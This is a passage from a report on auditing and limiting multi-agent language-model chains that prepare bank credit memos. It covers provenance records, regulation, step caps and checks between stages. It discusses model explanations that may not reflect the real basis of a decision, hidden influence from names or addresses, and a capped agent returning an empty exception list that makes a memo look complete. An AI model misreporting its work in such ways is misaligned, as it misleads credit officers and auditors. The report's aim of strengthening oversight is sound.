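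The agent's income figure of $118,000 is also a little puzzling. Smith earned $105,000 in 2023 and $112,000 in 2024, and his pay for the first three months of 2025 projects to $124,000 for the year. Nguyen and colleagues say the agent weighted its average towards recent earnings, but $118,000 is the plain average of the 2024 and 2025 figures. The choice of formula doesn't affect Smith's approval, since even $105,000 would give a ratio of 39.6%. It could matter a great deal across 500 loans if the agent used a more generous formula for some applicants than for others. Without a record of the formula, the examiner has to work it out loan by loan.

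Each agent lists the policies it tested, but there is no list of all the policies that applied to the loan or of any exceptions that a person granted. If none of the four logs mentions an exception, there may have been none, or someone may have granted one in a system that the agents don't write to. The final confidence score is also hard to interpret. The first three scores average 0.89 and multiply to 0.70, and the log doesn't show how the underwriting agent arrived at 0.87.

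Timestamps are a poor substitute for links. They can show that the income agent finished before the underwriting agent started, but not that the underwriting agent used the income agent's result. They may also give the wrong order. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, two machines' clocks differ by five seconds, enough to reverse the apparent order of two quick steps.

In their example, the missing links mean that the examiner spends 4.5 hours on Smith's file instead of half an hour. For 500 loans, that is 2,250 hours instead of 250, and the examination takes 11 months instead of three. Smith and these numbers are invented, and the numbers may be too high, since the shared application number makes it fairly easy to collect the four entries. The unanswered questions are a stronger argument for better records, because extra time can't recover an input that the agent never stored.

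### The record that would answer these questions

Before language models were in common use, designers of automated systems already wanted each agent to record which agents came before and after it. *Towards Auditability Requirements Specification Using an Agent-Based Approach* (2020), which covers software that distributes lawsuits in a Brazilian court, requires each agent to record the agents and inputs that activate it, and the agents and outputs that it activates. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) calls such links between language-model agents "decision provenance". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes arranging a system's audit records into "causal decision paths", so that a reader can trace how a decision was made without piecing together separate logs.

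Every step in preparing a credit memo needs an entry under one case number shared by all the systems involved. The entry should identify the earlier outputs the step used. It should also include the step's exact input, with the passage from the source document, because the document's name alone doesn't identify which of several figures the agent read. Finally, it should record the model and prompt versions, the result of any check, and any change a person made.

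The chemicals distributor's incorrect debt ratio of 3.2 shows how such a record works. The error began when an agent used adjusted earnings of €125 million instead of reported earnings of €100 million. The step numbers and other details below are illustrative.

| | Step 12: extract earnings | Step 15: standardise earnings | Step 21: compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | CM-2041 | CM-2041 | CM-2041 |
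| Drew on | Annual report, page 38 | Step 12 | Step 15 for earnings, step 16 for debt |
| Exact input | "Adjusted earnings: €125 million" | Adjusted earnings, €125 million | Earnings, €125 million; debt, €400 million |
| Output | Adjusted earnings, €125 million | Earnings, €125 million | 3.2 |
| Version | Model A, prompt 7 | Model A, prompt 3 | Ratio program 2.1 |
| Check | Figure appears on page: pass | None | Recalculation: pass |
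| Human edits | None | None | None |

An auditor reading from right to left can see that the word "adjusted" was in the input to step 15 and missing from its output. The auditor can also see from the row of checks that the error got through because neither check compared the definition of earnings with the bank's policy. The auditor can use the prompt's version number to look up the extraction agent's instructions.

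The approval needs its own entry because it covers the whole memo. The entry should name the credit officer, the loan size and risk the officer was authorized to approve, and the version of the credit policy in force that day. It should also identify the version of the memo the officer read. Without this, if the relationship manager changed the repayment schedule an hour later, the bank would appear to have approval for terms the officer never saw.

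The record should track human edits just as carefully. Suppose the relationship manager had spotted the problem and changed €125 million to €100 million in the draft. The record should keep both figures, the manager's name and the reason for the change. It should also show whether the chain recalculated the ratio, the rating and the policy test, or whether the manager corrected only one sentence.

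### Keeping the record usable

Agents that use different models and tools tend to produce evidence in different formats. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that each agent emit a trace record that includes the task it received and a structured account of its decision. It adds that a system must measure whether its evidence is complete across all the agents. In the case of Smith's loan, each of the four logs is complete, but together they still lack some of the evidence for the decision.

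How long the bank keeps the record also matters. In another invented case from Nguyen and colleagues, an employer has to explain 10,000 hiring decisions, but some of its agents' logs disappear after 90 days and others use incompatible formats, so investigators have comparable evidence for only 4,800. A 90-day limit would be even worse for a credit memo, because the packaging manufacturer's loan runs for five years and the bank may need the record most if the company defaults in the fourth.

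Full inputs contain confidential information about the borrower, so the bank can't let everyone read them for as long as the loan lasts. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends that trace systems support redaction, retention limits or a summary of where information came from. Each can remove the evidence an auditor needs. For example, a summary that recorded "earnings from annual report, page 38" would leave out the crucial word. One compromise is to keep the full text in a restricted store and put only a reference to it in the trace engineers use every day.

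*TRiSM for Agentic AI* also suggests storing records in a blockchain or another ledger that nobody can alter. Such a ledger would show that an entry hasn't changed since the agent wrote it, but the entry may have been wrong or incomplete from the start. For a bank that runs its own system, ordinary storage that doesn't allow overwriting would probably be enough.

Outside suppliers make the task harder. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures in systems of agents, warns that when agents belong to several organisations, each party may hold only part of the record. If a bank buys a memo workflow from a company that uses another company's model, the bank may have the finished draft, the supplier the prompts, and the model provider the exact version number. The bank can negotiate access to these much more easily before signing the contract than during an investigation.

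### How an audit differs from debugging

An auditor checks whether the bank had good grounds for a decision and whether the right person authorised it, while an engineer debugging the chain needs to find what to repair. *HANSARD* separates three questions that are easy to confuse: what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. An audit depends mostly on what happened and who is answerable, and debugging depends mostly on the cause.

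In the distributor's case, an auditor would find an unapproved policy exception and perhaps approval by someone too junior. These findings hold whichever agent made the mistake. The engineer would use the same record to decide whether to rewrite the extraction prompt, keep the word "adjusted" during standardisation, or add a check on definitions.

Sometimes only the auditor or only the engineer finds a problem. If a credit officer relies on an accurate memo but approves a loan beyond their authority, that is a serious audit finding, but the engineer has nothing to fix. If Smith's credit agent did miss $320 of monthly payments, an engineer should fix the agent, but the approval stands because the income agent used the right total.

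Debugging normally begins with a known failure, while an auditor may review a sample of mostly sound loans. A bank that kept full traces only for failed runs would have little to show such an auditor. It would also lack full traces for memos whose errors were discovered only after approval.

Rerunning the chain is often the best way to find a fault, but it can't replace the original record. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and even a successful rerun only shows what the system does now. The auditor needs to know what the system did when the loan was decided and what the credit officer saw. Automated tracing misidentifies the faulty step in most long runs, so it can suggest where to look but can't support an audit finding by itself.

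*HANSARD* uses the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference to the outcome. Debugging can then fail completely. Suppose two agents each extract the distributor's earnings and take the adjusted figure, and the next stage uses the higher of their two results. Correcting either agent alone would leave €125 million in the memo, so an engineer who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. The auditor would still find that the loan was over the limit and that the bank was responsible for it.

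### What a model's stated reasons can prove

Each agent that handled Smith's application logged its reasoning, but this text does not necessarily describe how the agent reached its result. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by producing text that plausibly follows from its input. If someone asks it afterwards why it approved a loan, its input includes the approval, and it can compose reasons that fit. According to *HANSARD*, such explanations account for a model's output, not the event that an investigator is trying to reconstruct.

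Reasoning that the model writes before it answers is somewhat better evidence, because the answer can depend on it, but the reasoning can still omit something that influenced the result. The underwriting agent's log gives strong credit and income as reasons to accept a loan that is fairly large relative to the value of the house. If Smith's name or address had also affected the decision, the log could contain the same words. The databases show that no agent looked up his race or religion, but a name or an address can hint at both.

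A more direct test is to change only the name and address and run each version of the application many times. If the approval rate differs, those details affect the decision. *HANSARD* notes that explanations based on changing an input don't naturally extend to an execution spread over several agents. The lender would therefore have to rerun the whole chain. If the credit agent wrote a slightly more cautious report because of the address, a test of the underwriting agent alone would take that report as given and miss the effect.

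Stated reasons are more useful for judging whether a decision was justified. An auditor can check whether Smith's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan size meet the lender's policy without knowing what went on inside the model. A credit officer who examines and accepts the reasons in a corporate memo can adopt them on the bank's behalf. The auditor can then hold the bank to those reasons, although they won't show whether something improper also influenced the draft.

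### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

None of the rules and guidance in Singapore, the United States and the European Union appears to require a limit on the number of steps or a check between agents. Singapore's voluntary framework comes closest, proposing checks before an agent acts.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises DBS, issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines describe what MAS expects, and institutions decide how to meet those expectations based on how they use AI. Institutions remain accountable for AI they buy from others.

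The guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, boards and senior managers must have clear responsibilities for AI, and institutions must be able to identify their AI systems and assess how much each one matters. *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a report in the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, lists data management, explainability, human oversight and testing among the controls due by 7 October 2028.

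Each institution will need an inventory of its AI that covers approved uses, training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. An auditor could use this inventory to find who is responsible for a memo system, but would need the step-by-step record to find which page the distributor's earnings came from.

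Banks will also have to decide how strictly to control a system that only drafts credit memos. The Straits Times reports that basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, and gives drafting e-mails and summarising internal meetings as examples. Credit decisions call for stricter controls. A memo system that can make a bank miss a policy exception, as in the distributor's case, belongs with credit decisions, even though a person makes the final decision.

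Neither newspaper mentions a limit on steps or a required check between agents. The Business Times says MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs on AI agents, so MAS may later set more specific expectations.

The framework for agents is a separate document, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS published with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. It covers what an agent has authority to do, how a system assesses a proposed action before carrying it out, and what records the institution keeps. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

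According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is also aimed at agents that act on their own, for example by making payments or approving credit applications, and not at those that only produce recommendations for a person to review. DBS says a credit manager makes the final decision in its memo system, so the system seems to fall outside SAFR's main purpose. A bank could still borrow the idea of a checkpoint, but it would have to place one where a figure passes from one agent to another, not just before the loan is approved.

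Another Singapore agency, IMDA, which oversees the digital economy, has a framework for agents in all industries. It advises organisations to define significant checkpoints in an agent's work, partly because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. The framework also does not require a check after every stage.

### The United States: agents outside the guidance

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance that US banks had long relied on to manage the risks of their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that generative AI and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the scope of the new guidance. The guidance contains no rule on how many steps a chain may take or what agents must check before passing on their work.

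Of the ten stages described at the start, perhaps only the internal rating falls within the guidance, which defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank's statistical rating model would normally qualify. The agents that extract accounts and draft text are excluded because they are generative AI, and the program that divides debt by earnings falls outside the definition because it does only simple arithmetic. A bank could follow the guidance carefully when validating its rating model, and the model could still grade the distributor too favourably because an agent outside the guidance had supplied the wrong earnings.

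Even for models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC says a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) adds that criticism can still follow when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

Banks therefore still need controls on their use of agents, despite the exclusion. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, says these tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to every bank. The OCC's lending handbook also still calls for proper support for a loan's approval and risk rating, and that applies whether a person or an agent wrote the analysis.

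More specific guidance may come later. When the three agencies issued the revised version, they said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request itself would not create new requirements.

### The European Union: rules for credit to individuals

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In credit, this covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, as opposed to companies) or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud. If Smith had applied to a lender in the EU, the four agents that assessed him would probably be classed as high-risk. The systems that write memos on the packaging manufacturer and the chemicals distributor ordinarily would not, because both borrowers are companies.

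The boundary is less clear when a corporate loan depends on an individual. The owner of a small company may guarantee its debt personally, and a sole trader has no separate company. If an agent assesses that person's creditworthiness, the bank would need to consider whether that part of the system is high-risk, even if the rest of the memo concerns a business.

The duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, include automatic logging and human oversight. They don't set a maximum number of steps or require one agent's output to pass a check before another agent uses it. A log could meet the logging duty and still resemble Smith's four databases, unless the bank chose to link each result to the earlier results it came from.

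## Step limits: what they count and what happens when one is reached

A bank that wants to limit its agent chains first has to decide what to count. Toolkits for building agents limit several things, and the same work can use up one limit while barely counting toward another.

### What a limit can count

Suppose an agent needs three years of the packaging manufacturer's annual reports. It requests all three downloads in one response, and the system runs them at the same time. The agent has taken four steps, one model call and three tool calls. But OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call plus any tool calls that follow from it, so the agent has used one turn. LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, counts super-steps. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, parts of a workflow that run in parallel share one super-step.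 If the builder made the model call and each download separate parts, the agent has used two super-steps, one for the model call and one for the three downloads.

Google's *Runtime Configuration* describes a limit on model calls in the company's Agent Development Kit. The same work would count as one call under this limit. A builder can switch the limit off by setting it to zero.

A depth limit counts how many agents have called one another in a row. The automation platform Blink allows five, which can be five different agents or the same agent five times. If two agents keep calling each other, the sixth call halts the run with an error. The depth limit doesn't restrict how much work each agent does, so Blink also limits each agent to 20 runs of the workflows it uses as tools.

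| Toolkit | What it counts | Default limit | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK (JavaScript) | Model turns in a run | 10 | Separate tool calls within a turn |
| LangGraph | Super-steps in a run | 10,007 | Separate parts that run in parallel |
| Google Agent Development Kit | Model calls in a run | 500 | Tool calls |
| Blink | Agents calling one another in a row | 5 | Work inside each agent |

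The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default limit of ten turns per run. When one agent hands over to another within a run, they share those ten turns. But if ordinary code starts a new run for each stage, each stage gets its own ten turns, so a ten-stage memo could take 100 turns without reaching the limit.

Limits on time and money are also common. Blink gives an agent 30 minutes by default and up to 14 days if the builder allows it. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a cap on how much an agent can spend in one session. Such limits control costs, but they are a poor guide to how hard a run will be to trace, because an agent waiting for a slow company register uses time without adding a step. A bank could also count whole stages, which may be what DBS does.

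### Stopping loops or keeping a chain traceable

Most of these limits are there to stop an agent that would otherwise never finish. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes LangGraph's limit as a way to prevent infinite loops, and Blink gives the same reason for its own. A limit with that purpose only has to be higher than the number of steps a normal run needs. The 75-agent memo system imagined earlier took 225 steps. Even if they all ran in sequence, LangGraph's default would let the system prepare the whole memo 44 times before stopping it. An investigator reading one step a minute would need about 21 working days to read a run that reached the limit.

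A cap meant to keep a chain traceable has to be much lower, and it depends on how many steps a person or a tracing tool can follow. *Control 2.17*, a community guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's Copilot Studio, recommends a depth of two or three agents to ensure proper oversight and make cascading failures less likely. It also recommends human review of critical actions and a "circuit breaker" that stops the chain after, for example, three failures in a row. The guide doesn't come from a regulator, and it warns that Copilot Studio doesn't enforce any of these limits, so a firm has to program them itself.

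The two purposes call for different responses when a run reaches the limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* tells builders to look for a loop, but adds that "complex graphs may hit the default limit naturally" and can use a higher one. That advice is sensible if the limit only guards against loops. If the bank set the limit to keep the chain traceable, raising it whenever a complicated borrower's memo needs more steps would defeat that purpose. Dividing the work into more segments would be better.

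### Eighty steps in ten segments

In a single line of 80 steps, a fault at the first step can reach the other 79. If the chain is divided into ten segments of eight, with a check after each segment, the same fault can reach only the seven later steps in its segment, and an investigator has eight steps to search instead of 80. This assumes that the checks catch every fault and never stop a correct result.

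The table shows other ways to divide the chain. The last column gives the average number of later outputs affected by faults in the first attempt at a memo, assuming each step has a 1% chance of introducing a fault.

| Steps in each segment | Checks | Most later steps a fault can reach | Average affected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 19 | 7.6 |
| 80 | 1 | 79 | 31.6 |

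All of this improvement comes from the checks. Without them, a fault at the third step could reach 77 later steps even if every segment stayed within its cap of eight steps, and the investigator would again have to search the whole chain.

Shorter segments limit the spread of faults better but need more checks. Suppose a check costs c, a step goes wrong with probability f, and each affected later step costs r to redo. With m steps in a segment, the average cost per step is c/m + fr(m − 1)/2, which is lowest when m = √(2c/(fr)). If f is 1% and a check by ordinary code costs a third as much as redoing a step, the best length is about eight steps. If a check by a person costs ten times as much as redoing a step, the best length is about 45. The formula leaves out the time spent tracing faults, and including it would favour shorter segments.

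In practice, a segment should end where the agent has produced something to test. The standardised accounts are a good place, because the bank can compare them with the annual report and its own definitions. A boundary after exactly eight steps might fall halfway through reading a cash flow statement, when there is nothing to check. Real checks also miss some faults, so the table gives the best case.

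### How to stop without losing the work

When a run reaches its limit, LangGraph, the OpenAI toolkit and Blink all normally end it with an error. The run then produces no memo, which is safer than producing a bad one, but finished work can be lost. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangChain user, nirgi, reported that the system didn't return the agent's partial results after the error. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* describes the same problem with OpenAI's toolkit, where a developer tried to continue after the error and got it again.

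To avoid this, the system has to save its work during the run. LangGraph can save the state after every super-step. When a run resumes, though, any part that was interrupted starts again from the beginning. If an agent had bought a credit report on the packaging manufacturer just before the interruption, it might buy a second one. LangChain therefore advises builders to make each part safe to run twice.

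After the chain reaches a step limit, the system should mark the memo as incomplete, both in a note at the top for readers and in a status that the bank's approval software can read, so that nobody can approve the loan by mistake. It should then hand the memo to a named person and show which stage stopped, what it was trying to do and what remains. For example, the relationship manager might see that the agent was looking for accounts the client has not filed yet, and ask the client for them.

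That person could also allow the agent 20 more steps, and the trace should record who did so and why. The software shouldn't grant the extension by itself, because a stage with a cap of 20 steps that restarts automatically four times can take 100.

### A memo that looks finished

Builders can also prevent the error from appearing. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, an older guide, shows how a workflow can count its remaining steps, finish early and return what it has. The Python version of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how a builder can replace the error with a "controlled final output". OpenAI's example is a message that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit, but the builder chooses the content and could return the latest draft with no warning.

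This could hide a problem in the chemicals distributor's memo even if the extraction agent had correctly taken reported earnings of €100 million. Suppose the policy test covers 12 rules, each rule takes two steps, and the stage has a cap of 20. The agent stops after ten rules. The limit on debt is the eleventh, so the agent never finds that the distributor's ratio of 4.0 is above the maximum of 3.5. It has found no exceptions so far, so it returns an empty list. The drafting agent then writes that the loan complies with policy, and the credit officer receives a memo that looks complete.

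An empty list can mean that the agent found no exceptions or that it didn't finish looking. The bank can remove the ambiguity by requiring the agent to mark each of the 12 rules as "pass", "exception" or "not tested". Ordinary code can then block assembly of the memo while any rule is marked "not tested". The same approach works for other stages with a known list of outputs, such as three years of accounts. It is harder to apply to the industry analysis, where nobody can list in advance everything the agent should find.

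### A million steps without an error

A long chain can finish without errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, models that attempted the whole puzzle alone usually solved it with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

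MAKER, Meyerson and colleagues' system, assigned each agent a single move. The agent received a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent.

For every move, the system asked the same model at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³). At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what the researchers saw for answers of normal length, a single vote per move would produce about 1,000 wrong moves over the whole puzzle. With a three-vote lead required, the chance of any wrong move in the puzzle is about 0.1%.

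The system also threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. The error rate rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model was confused. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It mainly helped by reducing the number of moves whose first two votes were wrong, which matters because voting fails when the same mistake keeps recurring. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the finished solution contained no errors.

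The system used GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and fairly cheap even then. It was extremely reliable, yet a cap of 20 steps on the whole run would have stopped it almost immediately. The result suggests that a bank should worry less about how many steps a run takes than about how many of them have no error correction. It also supports tight limits on how much each agent does and how long its answer can be.

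### Why a credit memo is not a puzzle

Given the strategy, each position in the puzzle has exactly one correct next move, so the system can count two answers as the same vote if they match character for character. Two good analyses of the packaging industry will never match that exactly, so another model would have to decide whether they agree, and it could be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy. They distinguish execution (carrying out a known plan) from insight (working out what to do), and they tested only execution. Deciding whether the packaging company's dependence on two customers threatens repayment requires much more than execution.

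The position of the disks also contains everything the next agent needs. A memo has no equivalent record, which is why a summary could lose the footnote about the packaging company's sold division.

Voting is least helpful when the agents share a mistake. In the puzzle, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that it got wrong both times, but credit documents can mislead every copy of a model in the same way. If the wording of the distributor's annual report leads the model to choose adjusted earnings 60% of the time, each vote has a 40% chance of being right. With a required lead of three votes, the correct figure wins 23% of the time, so the bank pays for at least three times as many calls and is more likely to get the wrong answer than with a single call.

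Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew every correct move. A bank can do something similar for parts of a memo with definite answers, such as a company's registration number or printed revenue, by testing agents on old files that staff have checked. Voting may be worth the extra computation for these parts. For ratios, ordinary code needs less computation and is more reliable, just as a short program can solve the puzzle.

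### Packing, handovers and hard cases

A builder can meet a low step limit by making each step do more. TanStack's *maxIterations*, from an open-source toolkit's documentation, notes that one model turn "can still emit many parallel tool calls" and recommends a separate limit for builders who want to restrict those calls. A builder could also ask one model call to extract the distributor's earnings, standardise them and compute the debt ratio. This would shorten the chain by two steps, but the trace would have a single entry from the annual report to the ratio of 3.2, so an investigator could no longer see where the word "adjusted" disappeared.

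Packing also makes voting more expensive, because agents have to agree on a whole sequence of actions, and long sequences match less often. In Meyerson and colleagues' theory, the cost of a reliable result is roughly proportional to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a step is right and m is the number of steps each agent performs. The cost rises exponentially with m, but at a 1% error rate, eight steps per agent cost only 7% more than one, and 80 cost 2.2 times as much. At a 10% error rate, eight steps cost twice as much as one, and 80 cost about 4,100 times as much. Packing a few simple actions together may therefore do little harm if the trace still records each result, but packing difficult ones is much riskier.

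Dividing a chain into segments can also lose information. If each segment starts with a fresh context, its agents have only what the previous segment passed on. Blink limits each input to 100 kilobytes and advises builders to pass on only the most relevant information, so a person or agent must decide what is relevant before knowing what later stages will need. For the distributor, a handover that contained only "earnings: €125 million" would repeat the original mistake. Adding the label from the annual report, the page number and a link to the full text would give later agents a way to notice the mistake. The bank can require these fields at every boundary, but an agent could still leave out a warning that doesn't fit any of them.

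The more serious objection is that a cap based on simple borrowers will stop memos on complicated ones, who may have the largest loans. According to *max iterations exceeded*, a guide from the data company Narrative, three rounds of model calls are enough for trivial requests, but multi-stage research often needs eight to 15. If extracting accounts takes 15 steps for one company and 300 for a group with 20 subsidiaries, a cap of 20 would stop the work on every such group. The bank could instead give each subsidiary its own segment, with the same cap and check. The total number of steps would grow with the size of the borrower, but each segment would stay short enough to trace.

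Some cases will still reach the cap, and handing them to a person only helps if that person has time to deal with them. If 5% of 1,000 memos a year stop early, staff have 50 to finish by hand. At 40%, staff have 400 and may start approving extensions without checking why each memo stopped.

The toolkits' default caps are general-purpose, so a bank has to find its own by experiment. It could prepare memos for the same 100 past borrowers with caps of 10, 20 and 40 steps per segment, using the same model, checks and planted errors each time. For each cap, it would count the completed memos and the wrong figures in them, and measure how long staff took to trace the planted errors. The bank should report results for simple and complicated borrowers separately, because a low cap could look accurate overall just by failing to finish the difficult memos.

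## Checks between stages: a test on 300 credit memos

Checks between segments can stop errors from spreading, but they miss some defects and hold up some correct work. A check's catch rate is the share of defects that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Both rates depend on what the check compares.

### What each kind of check can find

| Check | What it does | Defects it can find | Defects it tends to miss |
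|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Adds up totals, recalculates ratios, compares units, looks for empty fields | A balance sheet that doesn't balance, a ratio that doesn't follow from its inputs, a missing year | A wrong input that fits every calculation |
| Comparison with the source | Sets each figure or claim beside the page it came from | Miscopied digits, the wrong year, a dropped label | A real figure that doesn't fit the bank's definition |
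| Another model | Reads the text for contradictions and unsupported claims | A draft that calls debt coverage comfortable when the ratio has fallen | Mistakes that both models make |
| A person | Judges whether the figures and arguments make sense for this borrower | In principle, any defect | Whatever the person has no time to examine |

These kinds overlap, because code, a model or a person has to do the comparison with the source. Code can confirm that a figure appears on the page, but usually only a model or a person will notice a label such as "adjusted" beside it.

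Ordinary code is suited to checking anything with a formula. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors of 15 kinds in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked language models to find them. GPT-4o, which did best in the main test, caught 90% of the wrong units but only 22% of the wrong calculations. Just 6% of the calculation errors it reported were real. GPT-4o is an old model, but it may have had an advantage because it also generated the planted errors.

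Code can only test facts that are already in fields. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for insuring small businesses in which a language model first finds the relevant facts in loosely written applications, and explicit rules then determine the decision. The system also checks whether a decisive fact is missing and refers uncertain applications to a person. On synthetic applications, it did better than two simpler designs, especially when information was missing or a decision took several steps.

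Models that check a text against its source are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied medical notes that software drafts from a consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and asked a model to score each note against the transcript. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the eight versions of the check ranked it below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flawed note was missing a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

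A bank checking a real memo has no perfect version to compare it with. On single notes, the version of the check that ranked pairs best flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, so a flag was almost no evidence of an omission. A model from another family did better, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Fox and colleagues ran most of these checks without extended reasoning, to reflect what companies can afford on every note, so a slower check might find more.

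It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it the open question "is anything missing?" One version of this method caught 24.6% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. For the packaging manufacturer, a model could list every fact in the notes to the accounts, including the sold division, and look for each one in the memo.

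Even the more sensitive version missed most omissions, and both versions failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. A memo that described the sale in the company's history but ignored it in the cash flow analysis would probably pass.

### Six requirements and 1,800 items

In October 2026, *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models reviewing credit memos find more defects when several agents divide the requirements among themselves.

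A program wrote 300 memos of about 1,100 words each, using a public dataset of credit card customers and adding invented jobs and incomes. The borrowers are therefore individuals, and monthly income takes the place of a company's earnings. Each memo had to meet six requirements:

- The affordability calculation must use the monthly income stated in the employment section.
- The approved credit limit must be the same throughout.
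- Sums involving income must be correct.
- The limit, when expressed as a multiple of income, must be correct.
- Statements about repayment must match the six-month record.
- Periods of work must be possible given the applicant's age and education.

The test applied six requirements to each of 300 memos, giving 1,800 items. Of these, 1,136 were correct and 664, or 37%, had one of three kinds of defect. In 205 items, the memo contradicted itself without explanation, for example by stating a monthly income of NT$23,200 and later using NT$46,900. Another 230 contained a wrong sum or ratio.

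The remaining 229 defects came with an explanation. One memo lists an income of NT$37,000 but uses NT$31,700 in the affordability test, with a note that this leaves out NT$5,300 of overtime. The subtraction is right and the note makes sense on its own, but the mismatch is still a defect because the test is required to use the stated income.

Liu accepted a label only when three sources agreed: the program that wrote the memo, a separate program that recomputed the answer from the text, and Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model than any in the test. They agreed on all 1,800 items after Liu clarified the wording of two requirements. Because Liu knew which items were correct, the experiment could measure false alarms as well as missed defects.

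In the basic arrangement, one agent received the memo and all six requirements in a single call. In the other, three agents on the same model each received the whole memo and two of the requirements, worded identically. They had no special roles and didn't communicate. Liu told every agent to decide each requirement in at most three sentences of reasoning and not to return to it.

Liu ran both arrangements, and three variations described below, on four models. Qwen3.5 9B and 27B are fairly small open models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are commercial models from Anthropic. Each table cell gives the catch rate for all defects, then the false alarm rate.

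| Arrangement | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 61.3% / 16.0% | 79.2% / 4.7% | 82.5% / 1.3% | 99.4% / 0.0% |
| Team of three | 73.3% / 25.4% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 99.1% / 1.3% |
| Team that sees all the requirements | 75.3% / 27.3% | 81.5% / 6.2% | 85.8% / 1.3% | 99.4% / 0.3% |
| One agent three times, at least two flags | 58.9% / 14.0% | 84.0% / 4.8% | 84.3% / 0.3% | 99.7% / 0.0% |
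| One agent three times, any flag | 85.4% / 35.1% | 95.6% / 17.4% | 92.9% / 2.9% | 100.0% / 0.1% |

### More defects caught, more false alarms

The team's main advantage over the single agent was on defects that came with an explanation. With Qwen3.5 9B, the team caught 64% of them and the single agent caught 56%. The figures were 82% and 73% with Qwen3.5 27B, and 89% and 79% with Haiku. The gains with Qwen3.5 27B and Haiku were statistically significant after Liu corrected for the number of tests. With Sonnet, the single agent already caught every explained defect, so the team could not do better.

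The team also raised more false alarms on all four models, and the increase was significant on every model except Haiku. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct items that pass, changed by 0.02 or less. The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens, largely because all three agents had to read the whole memo.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave small models a whole document and asked about one type of error at a time instead of all 15 together. The average catch rate rose from about 28% to 37–38%, but the share of flags that were correct fell by more than half, from 32–37% to 12–16%.

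Liu read the 15 false alarms that Sonnet's team raised and found that most had the same cause. The agent that checked statements of income flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to the applicant's pay, but that sentence fell under the requirement on sums, which another agent checked. The single agent had both requirements and didn't make this mistake.

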